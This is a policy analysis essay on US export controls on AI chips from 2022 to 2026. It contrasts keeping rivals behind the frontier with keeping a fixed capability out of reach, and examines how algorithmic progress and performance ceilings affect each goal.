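# Keeping rivals behind or keeping a capability out of reach: two goals for AI compute control

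## The two goals and why algorithmic progress separates them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, linked together by the thousand. In a training run, which can last for months, the chips adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the chips carry out. Larger runs have fairly reliably produced more capable models. A small number of factories make nearly all the high-end chips, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, so a government that wants a say in who builds advanced AI has something physical to control.

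The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Such a restriction can have two different goals. The frontier-relative goal is to keep a rival at least a stated distance behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time and the companies that make them. The fixed-capability goal is to keep some or all actors from reaching one specified capability, whatever happens at the frontier.

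In late 2024, the American chip restrictions seemed to be keeping China behind, but they had failed to keep GPT-4-class models out of its reach. The top Chinese developers had reached that level by the middle of the year. One Chinese startup, 01.AI, had released a model called Yi-Lightning, which its founder said cost $3 million to train on a couple of thousand chips. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 ran from $80 million to $100 million. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) reports that Yi-Lightning tied with the first version of GPT-4o on a leaderboard of users' ratings and ranked below the newest GPT-4. Experts at the time thought Chinese developers might be as little as 18 months behind, a gap that could still fairly satisfy anyone who only wanted the restrictions to keep China behind.

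The evidence is thin in places. The $3 million is the founder's own figure, the ranking comes from a single leaderboard, and nobody can say how much of the lag the chip rules caused. But the pattern has lasted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the research group Epoch AI put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model half a year behind the best of 2026 is still much more capable than any that existed when the controls began.

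### How a chip control works

Export controls rarely ban a product outright. In the United States, an exporter needs a licence to ship a listed item to a listed destination, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant it. The decision depends heavily on the review policy, which tells officials how to treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal, and Loveless reports in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* that in practice they automatically rejected most applications. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application separately.

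In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved one group of chips from the stricter license review policy to the looser one for buyers in China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the export rules' measure of a chip's speed) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and the newer H200 also falls under the limit. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

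Rules like this one mainly affect the flow of new chips. They do much less about the stock of chips that a country or company has already installed. Barnett judges that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold, partly because smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Some rules do reach the stock. A BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or another listed country remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. Chips already in a foreign data centre can fall under the requirement if the operator starts using them this way, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

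### The two goals as conditions

Each goal comes down to an inequality. The fixed-capability goal holds while

compute the actor can gather < compute the capability requires

and the frontier-relative goal holds while

leader's compute ÷ rival's compute > a chosen value.

The ratio in the second line is a proxy for how far the rival is behind the leader. If the leader has ten times the rival's compute and both use the same methods, the rival can train today roughly what the leader could have trained when it had a tenth of its present compute.

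A policymaker needs to specify both goals further. To keep a capability out of reach, someone has to name the capability and the actors, since keeping it from a well-funded state laboratory is much harder than keeping it from a hobbyist. To keep rivals behind, someone has to decide how large the lead should be, which people seem to leave unspecified. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington on which several people told her that the United States needed a larger lead over China before it could be comfortable slowing its own AI development. She asked how large, and no one seemed to have a clear answer. Without a number, no one can tell whether the goal of being "further ahead" has been met.

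Real rules use both ratios and absolute quantities. The January cap of one half is a ratio, but it covers one product at a time and only new shipments, so it falls well short of fixing the ratio of the two countries' total compute. The November limit of 12 million TPP is an absolute quantity that does not change when the frontier moves. It need not reflect a fixed-capability goal, since a regulator may just want a simple line between small and large customers, but it behaves like a fixed-capability limit. If training methods become three times as efficient, the same 760 chips will do the work that about 2,300 do now.

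This kind of gain is algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given model performance with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is too wide to show much more than that the rate is high.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a small model of what happens as training gets cheaper. A developer spends i dollars on compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns the dollars into a budget of b operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the operations into performance p, by which they mean something directly measurable such as a model's error on test data:

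b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys more operations each year, and the same number of operations produces a better model. Together, these gains cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

A chip control interferes with the first function by limiting the rival's budget b to the chips it can get, however much it is willing to spend. The control does not directly affect the second function, so algorithmic progress keeps raising what the rival can do with the chips it has.

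On a graph of performance against investment, the curve slopes upward, and better efficiency moves the whole curve up and to the left. A given performance then costs less than it did, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Each actor also gets higher performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, so no efficiency gain in the model produces the first without the second.

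They follow three actors through a series of such shifts. The first is a large compute investor trying to advance the frontier. The second is what they call a secondary actor, such as a company that spends significant sums on training without trying to lead. The third is an individual with very little compute. A model acquires some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

At t=0, nobody's budget is large enough to reach that level. At t=1, after efficiency improvements, the large investor can reach it. The other two have better models than before but still fall short. The secondary actor reaches the level at t=2 and the individual at t=3, though nobody has spent more per model than at the start. By then the large investor is far beyond X, and the secondary actor is well beyond it too.

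In this sequence, a policy of keeping X from secondary actors works at t=1 but has failed by t=2. A policy of keeping X from individuals still works at t=2 but has failed by t=3. A policy of keeping the secondary actor behind the large investor is still working at t=3.

Some invented numbers show why. Say the leader has 100,000 chips, the rival has 10,000, and a dangerous capability takes 40,000 chips running for three months. The rival is short by a factor of four. Methods double in efficiency, and the capability now takes 20,000 chips. They double again and it takes 10,000, which the rival has. The fixed-capability condition has ended without a single smuggled chip or a single new sale. Over the same two doublings, the leader's 100,000 chips have come to do what 400,000 did before, and the rival's 10,000 do what 40,000 did. The leader is still ahead ten to one. In symbols, let C be the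 compute each side has, R the compute that the capability required when the control began, E the gain in efficiency since then, and k the chosen ratio:

fixed-capability: C_rival < R / E

frontier-relative: (E × C_leader) / (E × C_rival) > k

E stays in the first line but cancels out of the second. The rest of the argument depends on how fast E grows and whether E is really the same for both sides.

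For someone with ten chips, the capability in this example is twelve doublings away, so continued algorithmic progress would eventually bring it within reach. Barnett follows this trend to the point where a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model and compute controls are no longer feasible. Well before that, he argues, a regime built on a compute threshold weakens, because regulators have to keep lowering the legal limit on large, monitored clusters of chips while small, unmonitored clusters become powerful enough to matter. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, which seems right, since nobody knows how to make researchers forget a method they have learned.

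The same facts can support a more relaxed conclusion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that a given capability will take less and less compute, but argues that the same advances usually improve the largest models too. It concludes that actors with more compute will very likely stay ahead, and that an international scheme can concentrate on governing the moving frontier instead of defending fixed limits forever. The claim about who stays ahead is the performance effect. The policy conclusion also assumes that the danger lies with whoever has the strongest model. If the danger is that anyone at all has Capability X, then the individual has it at t=3, and the leader's more capable models help only to the extent that stronger models can defend against weaker ones.

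### What the model leaves out

Pilz and colleagues first assume, for simplicity, that every actor keeps its compute investment constant, benefits equally from new efficiency gains, and has only the models it trains itself. They later relax all three assumptions. The two goals depend on these assumptions in different ways.

Investment is not constant, and its growth has mostly favored the leaders. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with the growth concentrated among the largest spenders. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. When the leader scales up and the rival can't, the ratio between them widens, so the frontier-relative goal is easier to meet than in the simple model. The leader's spending doesn't help with the fixed-capability goal, because it doesn't change what a rival can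 do with 10,000 chips. If the rival also scales up, it reaches the capability sooner.

Equal access to new methods is also doubtful. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread only when they leak, when employees change jobs, or when somebody else works them out. Secrecy helps both goals. The rival's E grows more slowly than the leader's, so the capability stays out of reach for longer and the leader's effective advantage grows. Even without secrecy, much algorithmic progress depends on scale and gives a larger boost to developers who already have more compute, according to work cited in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). But the paper also notes that developers on a fixed budget keep gaining so long as the field shares any progress at all.

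A shortage of chips would probably slow the rival's own research to some extent. Hampton mentions a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but lacked the compute to apply them to clips longer than a few seconds. As a general remedy, though, a chip shortage looks weak. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) analyzes compute caps and suggests that only very tight ones would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

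The assumption that actors have only the models they train themselves fails most abruptly. Developers sell access to their models, some publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and spies may steal them. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while the finished model runs on a single cluster of only a few. Once the parameters are public, an actor needs only enough compute to run the model, which nearly any organised group can obtain. Publication also weakens the frontier-relative goal, but only by bringing rivals who were further behind up to the level of the best published model.

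### Performance ceilings

So far a steady ratio of compute has meant a steady lead in performance. That no longer holds if performance can't go much higher, or if going higher stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger training run would add next to nothing. Pilz and colleagues allow for technical ceilings, where a model has already extracted all the relevant information in its data, though they report that the researchers who proposed this found it only in a toy experiment. Practical ceilings are easier to find. For example, a voice-control program that has to recognise a fixed list of commands doesn't do its job any better by learning rarer words. Near either kind of ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues, so smaller actors catch up.

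Fogelson and colleagues give this a precise form. Take two developers whose effective compute (raw compute multiplied by all the gains in efficiency) grows exponentially from the same starting point C_0, one by a factor a each year and the other, who also keeps increasing its investment, by a larger factor b. Let P be any smooth measure of performance that never falls as compute rises. They call P "meek" if, for every such pair of growth rates,

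P(b^t × C_0) − P(a^t × C_0) → 0 as t grows,

and "mighty" if the gap persists. Any measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers climb towards the same limit. A measure without an upper bound is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (given some mild conditions on its shape), and hardly anything grows that slowly.

This result is awkward for the frontier-relative goal because the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's grows every year without limit. The earlier condition on that ratio is therefore met by a widening margin, yet the rival's models still end up practically indistinguishable from the leader's on a bounded measure.

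Chess is one of their examples. A standard method gives each player a strength score and calculates a player's chance of winning as its own score divided by the sum of both scores. Suppose a human champion has strength 1, the rival's chess engine 1,000 and the leader's engine 1,000,000, and ignore draws. The engines win 99.9% and 99.9999% of their games against the champion, a difference that hardly matters to the champion. But when the engines play each other, the leader's wins 99.9% of the time. Win rate against humans is therefore a meek metric and strength score a mighty one, even though both describe the same engines.

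Many dangerous capabilities resemble the games against the champion. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reliably reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the harm becomes possible once a model can do these things, so they describe compute controls against such capabilities as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling". Other quantities, such as how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast, and how well the attack adapts to a defender's responses, are more like the games between engines. There, a lead in compute can keep giving an advantage indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about algorithmic trading, where a marginal speed advantage is enough to profit from tiny market inefficiencies.

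The convergence may also be slow. On a bounded measure the gap typically widens before it narrows, so a government's lead could grow for years on a capability that its rival will eventually match. Test scores can also make a lead look smaller than it is. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that top Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. That is compatible with a lag of six or seven months, because scores on a test with a maximum mark bunch together as models approach the top.

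## What US chip controls have said they are for, 2022 to 2026

Governments rarely say which of the two goals they have chosen. Between 2022 and 2026, US officials justified limits on AI chips by citing Chinese weapons, the American lead in AI, chemical and biological attacks by anyone, and the sales of American chipmakers. To tell which goal a control serves, a reader has to look at the limits it sets as well as the reasons officials give for it.

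### A test to apply to any control

The stated purpose of a chip control may be to prevent a capability, such as a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, to prevent a particular use of the chips, such as designing missiles, or to keep a gap between the United States and a rival. It may also refer only to national security in general. A useful check is whether an official could tell, a year later, that the control had failed. "China must not have X" passes if X is specific enough to test for, but "China must not modernise its military" does not, because any military modernises to some degree every year.

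The purpose of a limit also depends on how it changes as the frontier moves. A cap set as a share of US purchases rises when US purchases rise, so it maintains a ratio between the two countries. A cap that regulators lowered each year in step with algorithmic progress would keep a capability out of reach for longer, but none of the measures below works this way. Most set a number that stays fixed until the rule is amended.

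A number that stays put affects the two goals in opposite ways. Suppose a rule bars the sale of any chip that scores above 5,000 on some scale of speed, and the leader's best chip scores 10,000. If the leader's chips double in speed every two years, its best chip scores 40,000 after four years. The leader's advantage per chip has grown from two to one to eight to one without any amendment. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, one of the rival's permitted chips now does the work that 81 did at the start. The limit has become stricter as a way of preserving a lead and much weaker as a way of withholding a capability. (The rival can also make up for slow chips by buying more of them, unless the rule limits quantity too.)

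Finally, controls differ in whom they restrict. A rule can apply to shipments to a country, to companies headquartered in that country wherever they operate, to military users only, or to the whole world. If the danger is that anyone could use a capability, a rule that restricts only Chinese companies does not address most of the danger.

A rule usually states its purpose in the preamble, which courts don't enforce against exporters. The limits are in the regulation itself, and an exporter who ignores them can go to prison. Officials' speeches aren't legally binding, but they are often franker than the preamble or the regulation.

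### September 2022: as large a lead as possible

In a speech on technology competition on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said earlier policy had followed a "sliding scale", on which the United States only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He instead wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

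Sullivan's speech changed how the limits would behave, but the policies before and after it were both relative to the frontier. He asked for a larger gap and named no capability that China must not reach, so the speech was not a move from relative limits to absolute ones, though people sometimes read it that way.

The older policy was more precise in one way, because "a couple of generations" is a number. An official could check it each year and release older chips as newer ones came out. The newer goal, a lead "as large as possible", has no number, so nobody can say when it has been met. Qian ran into the same problem when she asked people in Washington how much of a lead would be enough. The newer goal also gives no reason ever to loosen a limit. A fixed limit on chip speed suits it well, because the gap per chip widens every time an American company releases something faster.

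### 2022 to 2024: weapons and military modernisation

Three weeks after the speech, on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first in the current series of chip rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts that the rule covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. The rule also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Applications to ship the listed chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

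BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using the restricted chips to build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and to commit human rights abuses. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a law firm summary on Mondaq, likewise describes the rules as an attempt to stop China from acquiring items that could help modernise its military.

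This looks like a fixed-capability goal, since there is something China is not supposed to have. But "advanced military systems" is a very broad end use, and BIS did not name an AI capability, or a size of training run, at which the harm would begin. The limit also applied regardless of use, so a Chinese video company and a Chinese missile laboratory both needed a licence for the same chip, and both could expect a refusal. Officials have usually defended this by pointing to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces can draw on the technology of private companies. If that is right, only a broad ban works. But someone pursuing the largest possible lead would write the same ban, so we can't tell from the text which motive mattered more.

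The next rules came out on 17 October 2023. In a later release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said they reinforced the 2022 controls, to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The purpose was nearly the same, but BIS revised what the rules covered. It replaced one of its measures, the speed of the links between chips, with performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. Chips below the new limit could still fall into what the Mondaq summary calls a "gray zone", where the exporter had to notify the government first. BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch shipments that reached China through third parties, and added 13 organisations to its list of restricted parties.

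A less conspicuous change shifted the rule's focus from places to companies. From 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent company, wherever the company's office was. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this in May. The change makes sense under either goal when the worry is Chinese developers, who can train a model in Singapore as well as in Shenzhen, but it does nothing about developers from other countries.

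The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the last big package of Biden-era China rules on 2 December 2024. It brought high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, under control. It also widened its claims over chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), a lawyers' note, reports that BIS added 140 organisations to its restricted list and gives advanced weapon systems, AI and advanced computing as the uses BIS had in mind.

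Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* uses a new verb for the December 2024 package, describing it as aimed at *delaying* China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic semiconductor industry. Delay is a more modest and realistic goal for a compute limit than prevention. But a delay has to be measured against a specific capability, and "advanced AI" at the time meant models that many companies had matched a year or so later. Without a stated capability and length of delay, no one could check afterwards whether the rule had worked.

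Impairing the Chinese chip industry helps with either goal, because the compute a rival can gather includes the chips it makes at home. But it may conflict with refusing to sell chips to China, as became clear in the later argument over Nvidia's sales.

### January 2025: a rule for the whole world

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The accompanying release was unusually specific about the dangers. It warned that malicious actors might use AI to make chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks, spy on whole populations or violate human rights, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also spoke of keeping the most advanced AI from foreign adversaries while sharing the benefits with partner countries.

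The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes two kinds of control, one of them on chips. BIS sorted the world into three tiers: close allies, who could buy fairly freely; countries under a US arms embargo and Macau, which could not; and a middle tier of everybody else. A country in the middle tier could receive about 790 million TPP through 2027, or some 50,000 H100s, not counting chips bought under special authorisations. Small orders needed no licence. An American cloud company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier.

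The chip side of the rule contained both types of limit. The 50,000-chip limit was absolute, while the shares of one half and 7% allowed more chips as the frontier grew, because a company that doubled its computing power at home could also double what it installed abroad. The shares would have kept most of the leading companies' capacity in trusted places however large the total became.

The other control was BIS's licence requirement for the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Of these measures, it came closest to a fixed-capability control. It applied worldwide, to finished models instead of chips, and used the size of the training run as a stand-in for what a model could do.

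The rule had two weaknesses as a control on a fixed capability. BIS applied the requirement only to closed models, so a developer could still publish the weights of an equally capable model. The threshold also stayed fixed, even though the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. At Barnett's lowest rate of progress, a factor of three a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, which is below the threshold. The rule would have continued to cover the largest training runs, so it would have worked better as a control on frontier models than on any particular dangerous capability.

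Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes BIS's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving cooperative countries access to the best American models and large clusters. Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, objected that the controls threatened to break up global supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. Ned Finkle of Nvidia said they would not improve security and would cover technology already found in gaming PCs.

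The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS complained, among other things, that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, read the three guidance documents released with the announcement as a narrower focus on China's access. If that reading is right, the administration kept the goal of restricting a rival but dropped the controls on the rest of the world, and with them the policy's broader concern about chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

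### 2025: selling as a purpose

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, aimed to deny foreign adversaries access to advanced computing power, and recommended better enforcement and features that verify where a chip is. It also aimed to export the whole American "technology stack" (chips, models, software and standards) to every country willing to join an American alliance, so that those countries would not turn to rivals. An executive order of the same day set up a programme for these exports. In October the Department of Commerce (2025) asked the public how to choose the groups of companies that would offer the full stack.

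The plan was a strategy paper and did not change any chip limits. It names an adversary and a competition to win, but it does not specify which capability the controls should withhold or how large a lead the US should have.

Exporting chips to allies is largely compatible with restricting them, and the disagreement is about selling to China. In July 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a slower chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, while staying a step ahead of what Chinese companies could make.

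The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece otherwise sympathetic to tighter rules, says the strongest argument against them is that they help Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. According to this argument, Chinese programmers write their AI software for Nvidia chips when they can get them and for Huawei chips when they can't, which gives Huawei a guaranteed market, more revenue and many users to find faults in its chips.

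Keeping China dependent on US chips is a different aim from both goals, but it affects both. Selling chips raises the compute a rival has now in the hope of lowering what it can make later. That could serve a frontier-relative goal, provided the chips sold are fewer than the Chinese chips they prevent. It almost necessarily works against a fixed-capability goal, because the sold chips arrive at once, while the Chinese chips they might prevent would mostly have come later, when a given capability takes less compute and the rival needs them less.

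The argument also depends on Chinese buyers going along with it. China's government has its own reasons to favour Huawei, and it can discourage purchases even when Washington permits them. By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from chips for Chinese data centres was near zero, by the company's account in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It is hard to judge a policy of creating dependence a success when there are almost no sales.

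On 8 December 2025, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. He excluded the newer Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. He mentioned national security, American jobs and taxpayers, but did not name a capability to keep from China or a gap to maintain. His choice of chip nevertheless implied a gap. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, as Eastland explains in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, and Vera Rubin is two ahead. Selling the older generation while holding back the newer ones is a sliding scale, much like the one Sullivan said the United States had given up.

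### January 2026: China's computing power should not exceed America's

BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule contains the familiar limits on speed and memory, the switch from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the cap of one half. Its preamble gives several purposes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by citing the need to maintain the "technological superiority" of the United States and the security benefits of its leadership in AI. Further on, it explained the conditions as a way to make sure that China's computing resources "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This purpose is frontier-relative, and "do not exceed" implies that k, the chosen ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's, is 1, although BIS did not give a number. China could have 99% as much computing power as the United States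 and still satisfy it. That is an odd limit for an agency that also wrote of superiority, and it falls far short of seeking as large a lead as possible.

The operative limit is tighter than that. The cap of one half makes k equal to 2 for each product, and BIS applies it to everything shipped since American customers first received that product. Because the count is cumulative, China's allowance depends on American purchases of an old product and hardly at all on advances at the frontier. If American companies have bought two million units of a chip, China may have one million. That allowance grows if American companies keep buying the chip and stops growing if they switch to a newer model.

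BIS also wanted to give American customers priority. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips, and that Chinese orders will not use factory capacity that could make similar or better chips for users in the United States. The Gain AI Act, which Congress had just dropped under lobbying from Nvidia, would similarly have given American buyers first claim on chips. The certification requirement may slow sales to China when factories are busy, but it does not guarantee a minimum US lead over China.

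The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a customer from publishing the weights of a model trained on rented H200s. It is unclear how BIS would detect a breach inside China.

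So one rule contains a gap, a ratio, a protection for domestic supply and a list of forbidden weapons. Its limits mostly serve the gap. The weapons clauses rely on the buyer's word, whereas an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before any are exported. Perhaps tellingly, the text does not mention market share, Chinese dependence or the 25%.

### November 2026: closing a way round

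Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in these years, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. In mid-November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule to deal with this, effective 19 November.

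The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as ensuring that remote computing cannot be used to circumvent existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current name for AI.) The release also contains a commitment to "the global adoption of American technology". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a purpose from the rule itself, preventing certain foreign actors from using advanced computing power based on US technology to threaten national security and foreign policy interests. None of these statements specifies a capability to keep out of reach or a lead to maintain over rivals. A rule against circumvention serves the purposes of the rules it protects, and by November 2026 those rules had several.

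The main provisions are these:

- The licence requirement for foreign data centres that give companies from China and other listed countries more than 12 million TPP treats linked data centres as one, so an operator can't escape by splitting its capacity between sites.
- If a data centre can't or won't explain who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knew.
- Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.
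- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company, or has an American parent, and the supplier reports the shipments each month.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to clear an advanced chip from a designer that BIS has not approved.

BIS also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after it stopped enforcing the rule. This ended the country tiers and the control on model weights, though BIS kept its claim over certain chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 12 million TPP threshold is stricter than the Diffusion Rule's, which let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote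 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

One exception comes closer to naming a capability than anything in the stated purpose. BIS left out computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that rank products, posts or videos for users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. This is a crude way to sort AI by what it does, since it only separates one harmless kind from everything else, but it shows that BIS can write a rule that depends on how computing power is used.

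The rule applies to companies according to where they are headquartered, but it also reaches firms that serve them. On BIS's reading of the words "for an entity", an American or European firm's rental of a foreign data centre can also count towards the limit if the firm uses it to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the rule does not cover a Chinese company renting in Virginia, though the newsletter expects BIS to clarify this. Any non-Chinese group with no Chinese customers can also rent as much as it can pay for, unless some other control applies. This last gap is the one that matters for the chemical and biological dangers that officials named in January 2025.

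### Early December 2026

The November rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change it. Congress has also moved closer to setting its own limits. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that House and Senate leaders, and then the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill at that point, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

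The AI Overwatch Act is the most important of these bills for the two goals. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Because the limit is fixed and the newer Vera Rubin chips are already on sale, the per-chip gap between what those countries could buy and the newest chips would widen for as long as the ban lasted. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad and, according to The Standard, give Congress a larger role in reviewing rule changes. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, which serves the older purpose of holding back China's own production.

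Nvidia has also changed course and stopped selling the H200s it had licences for. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the company announced its own limits on the types and quantities of chips it exports on 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to Congress that some of its chips had ended up in China. The limits are meant to protect the American advantage in AI, and Nvidia said it would adjust them over time. If it does, they would again be a sliding scale, this time set by the seller.

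### Where reasons, law and limits disagree

The legal basis for all the BIS rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its statement of policy covers exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and also says that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology. BIS can therefore justify a rule by citing weapons, the US lead, or both. The licensing policy for advanced chips is in a section of the regulations headed "Regional stability", which describes neither purpose. BIS can also impose these changes without prior notice or public comment, so nobody has to reconcile the purposes before a rule takes effect, which may be part of why they have accumulated.

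The military reason is the hardest to reconcile with the January 2026 rule. In 2022 and 2023 BIS treated the H100 as critical for military advantage and refused it to Chinese buyers of every kind. In 2026 it allowed sales of the H200, a newer chip with about the same TPP and faster memory, to buyers who promise no military use. If military-civil fusion made such promises worthless in 2022, BIS did not explain what had changed. American companies had moved on to faster chips by then, which is a good reason to release an older chip under a frontier-relative goal. But if the goal is to keep military AI from China, there was more reason to keep the limit, because the older chip had become more useful. Even at the bottom of Barnett's range, three years of algorithmic progress let one chip do the training work that had taken 27. A government that relaxes a limit because its own frontier has advanced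 is probably trying to protect its lead, even if the preamble cites weapons.

The rules are also inconsistent about where Chinese companies may install chips. The January 2026 rule gives case-by-case review to a Chinese company that installs H200s in China, where American officials can see very little, but keeps the presumption of denial if the same company installs them in Malaysia. The November rule then makes renting chips in Malaysia subject to case-by-case review too, above 12 million TPP. Neither of the security goals explains these differences. A wish to compete with Huawei in its home market would explain the more lenient treatment of installations in China, but BIS did not give that as a reason.

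The quantity limits are similarly mismatched. A Chinese company needs BIS's permission to rent the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s abroad. H200s bought and installed in China have no per-buyer threshold, only a cap on total sales of the product. Both routes go through a licence, so officials could make them consistent in how they decide applications. But ChinaTalk notes that BIS has stated no factors for reviewing applications under the November data centre control, so applicants have to guess which purpose will count.

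BIS may not have the power to regulate remote access. It used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it the authority, apparently because it thought it needed a law. Congress hasn't passed the act, and it was not among the three bills cleared for the defence package, although the AI Overwatch Act partly overlaps with it. Nvidia says it supports legislation to give the rule a firm legal basis.

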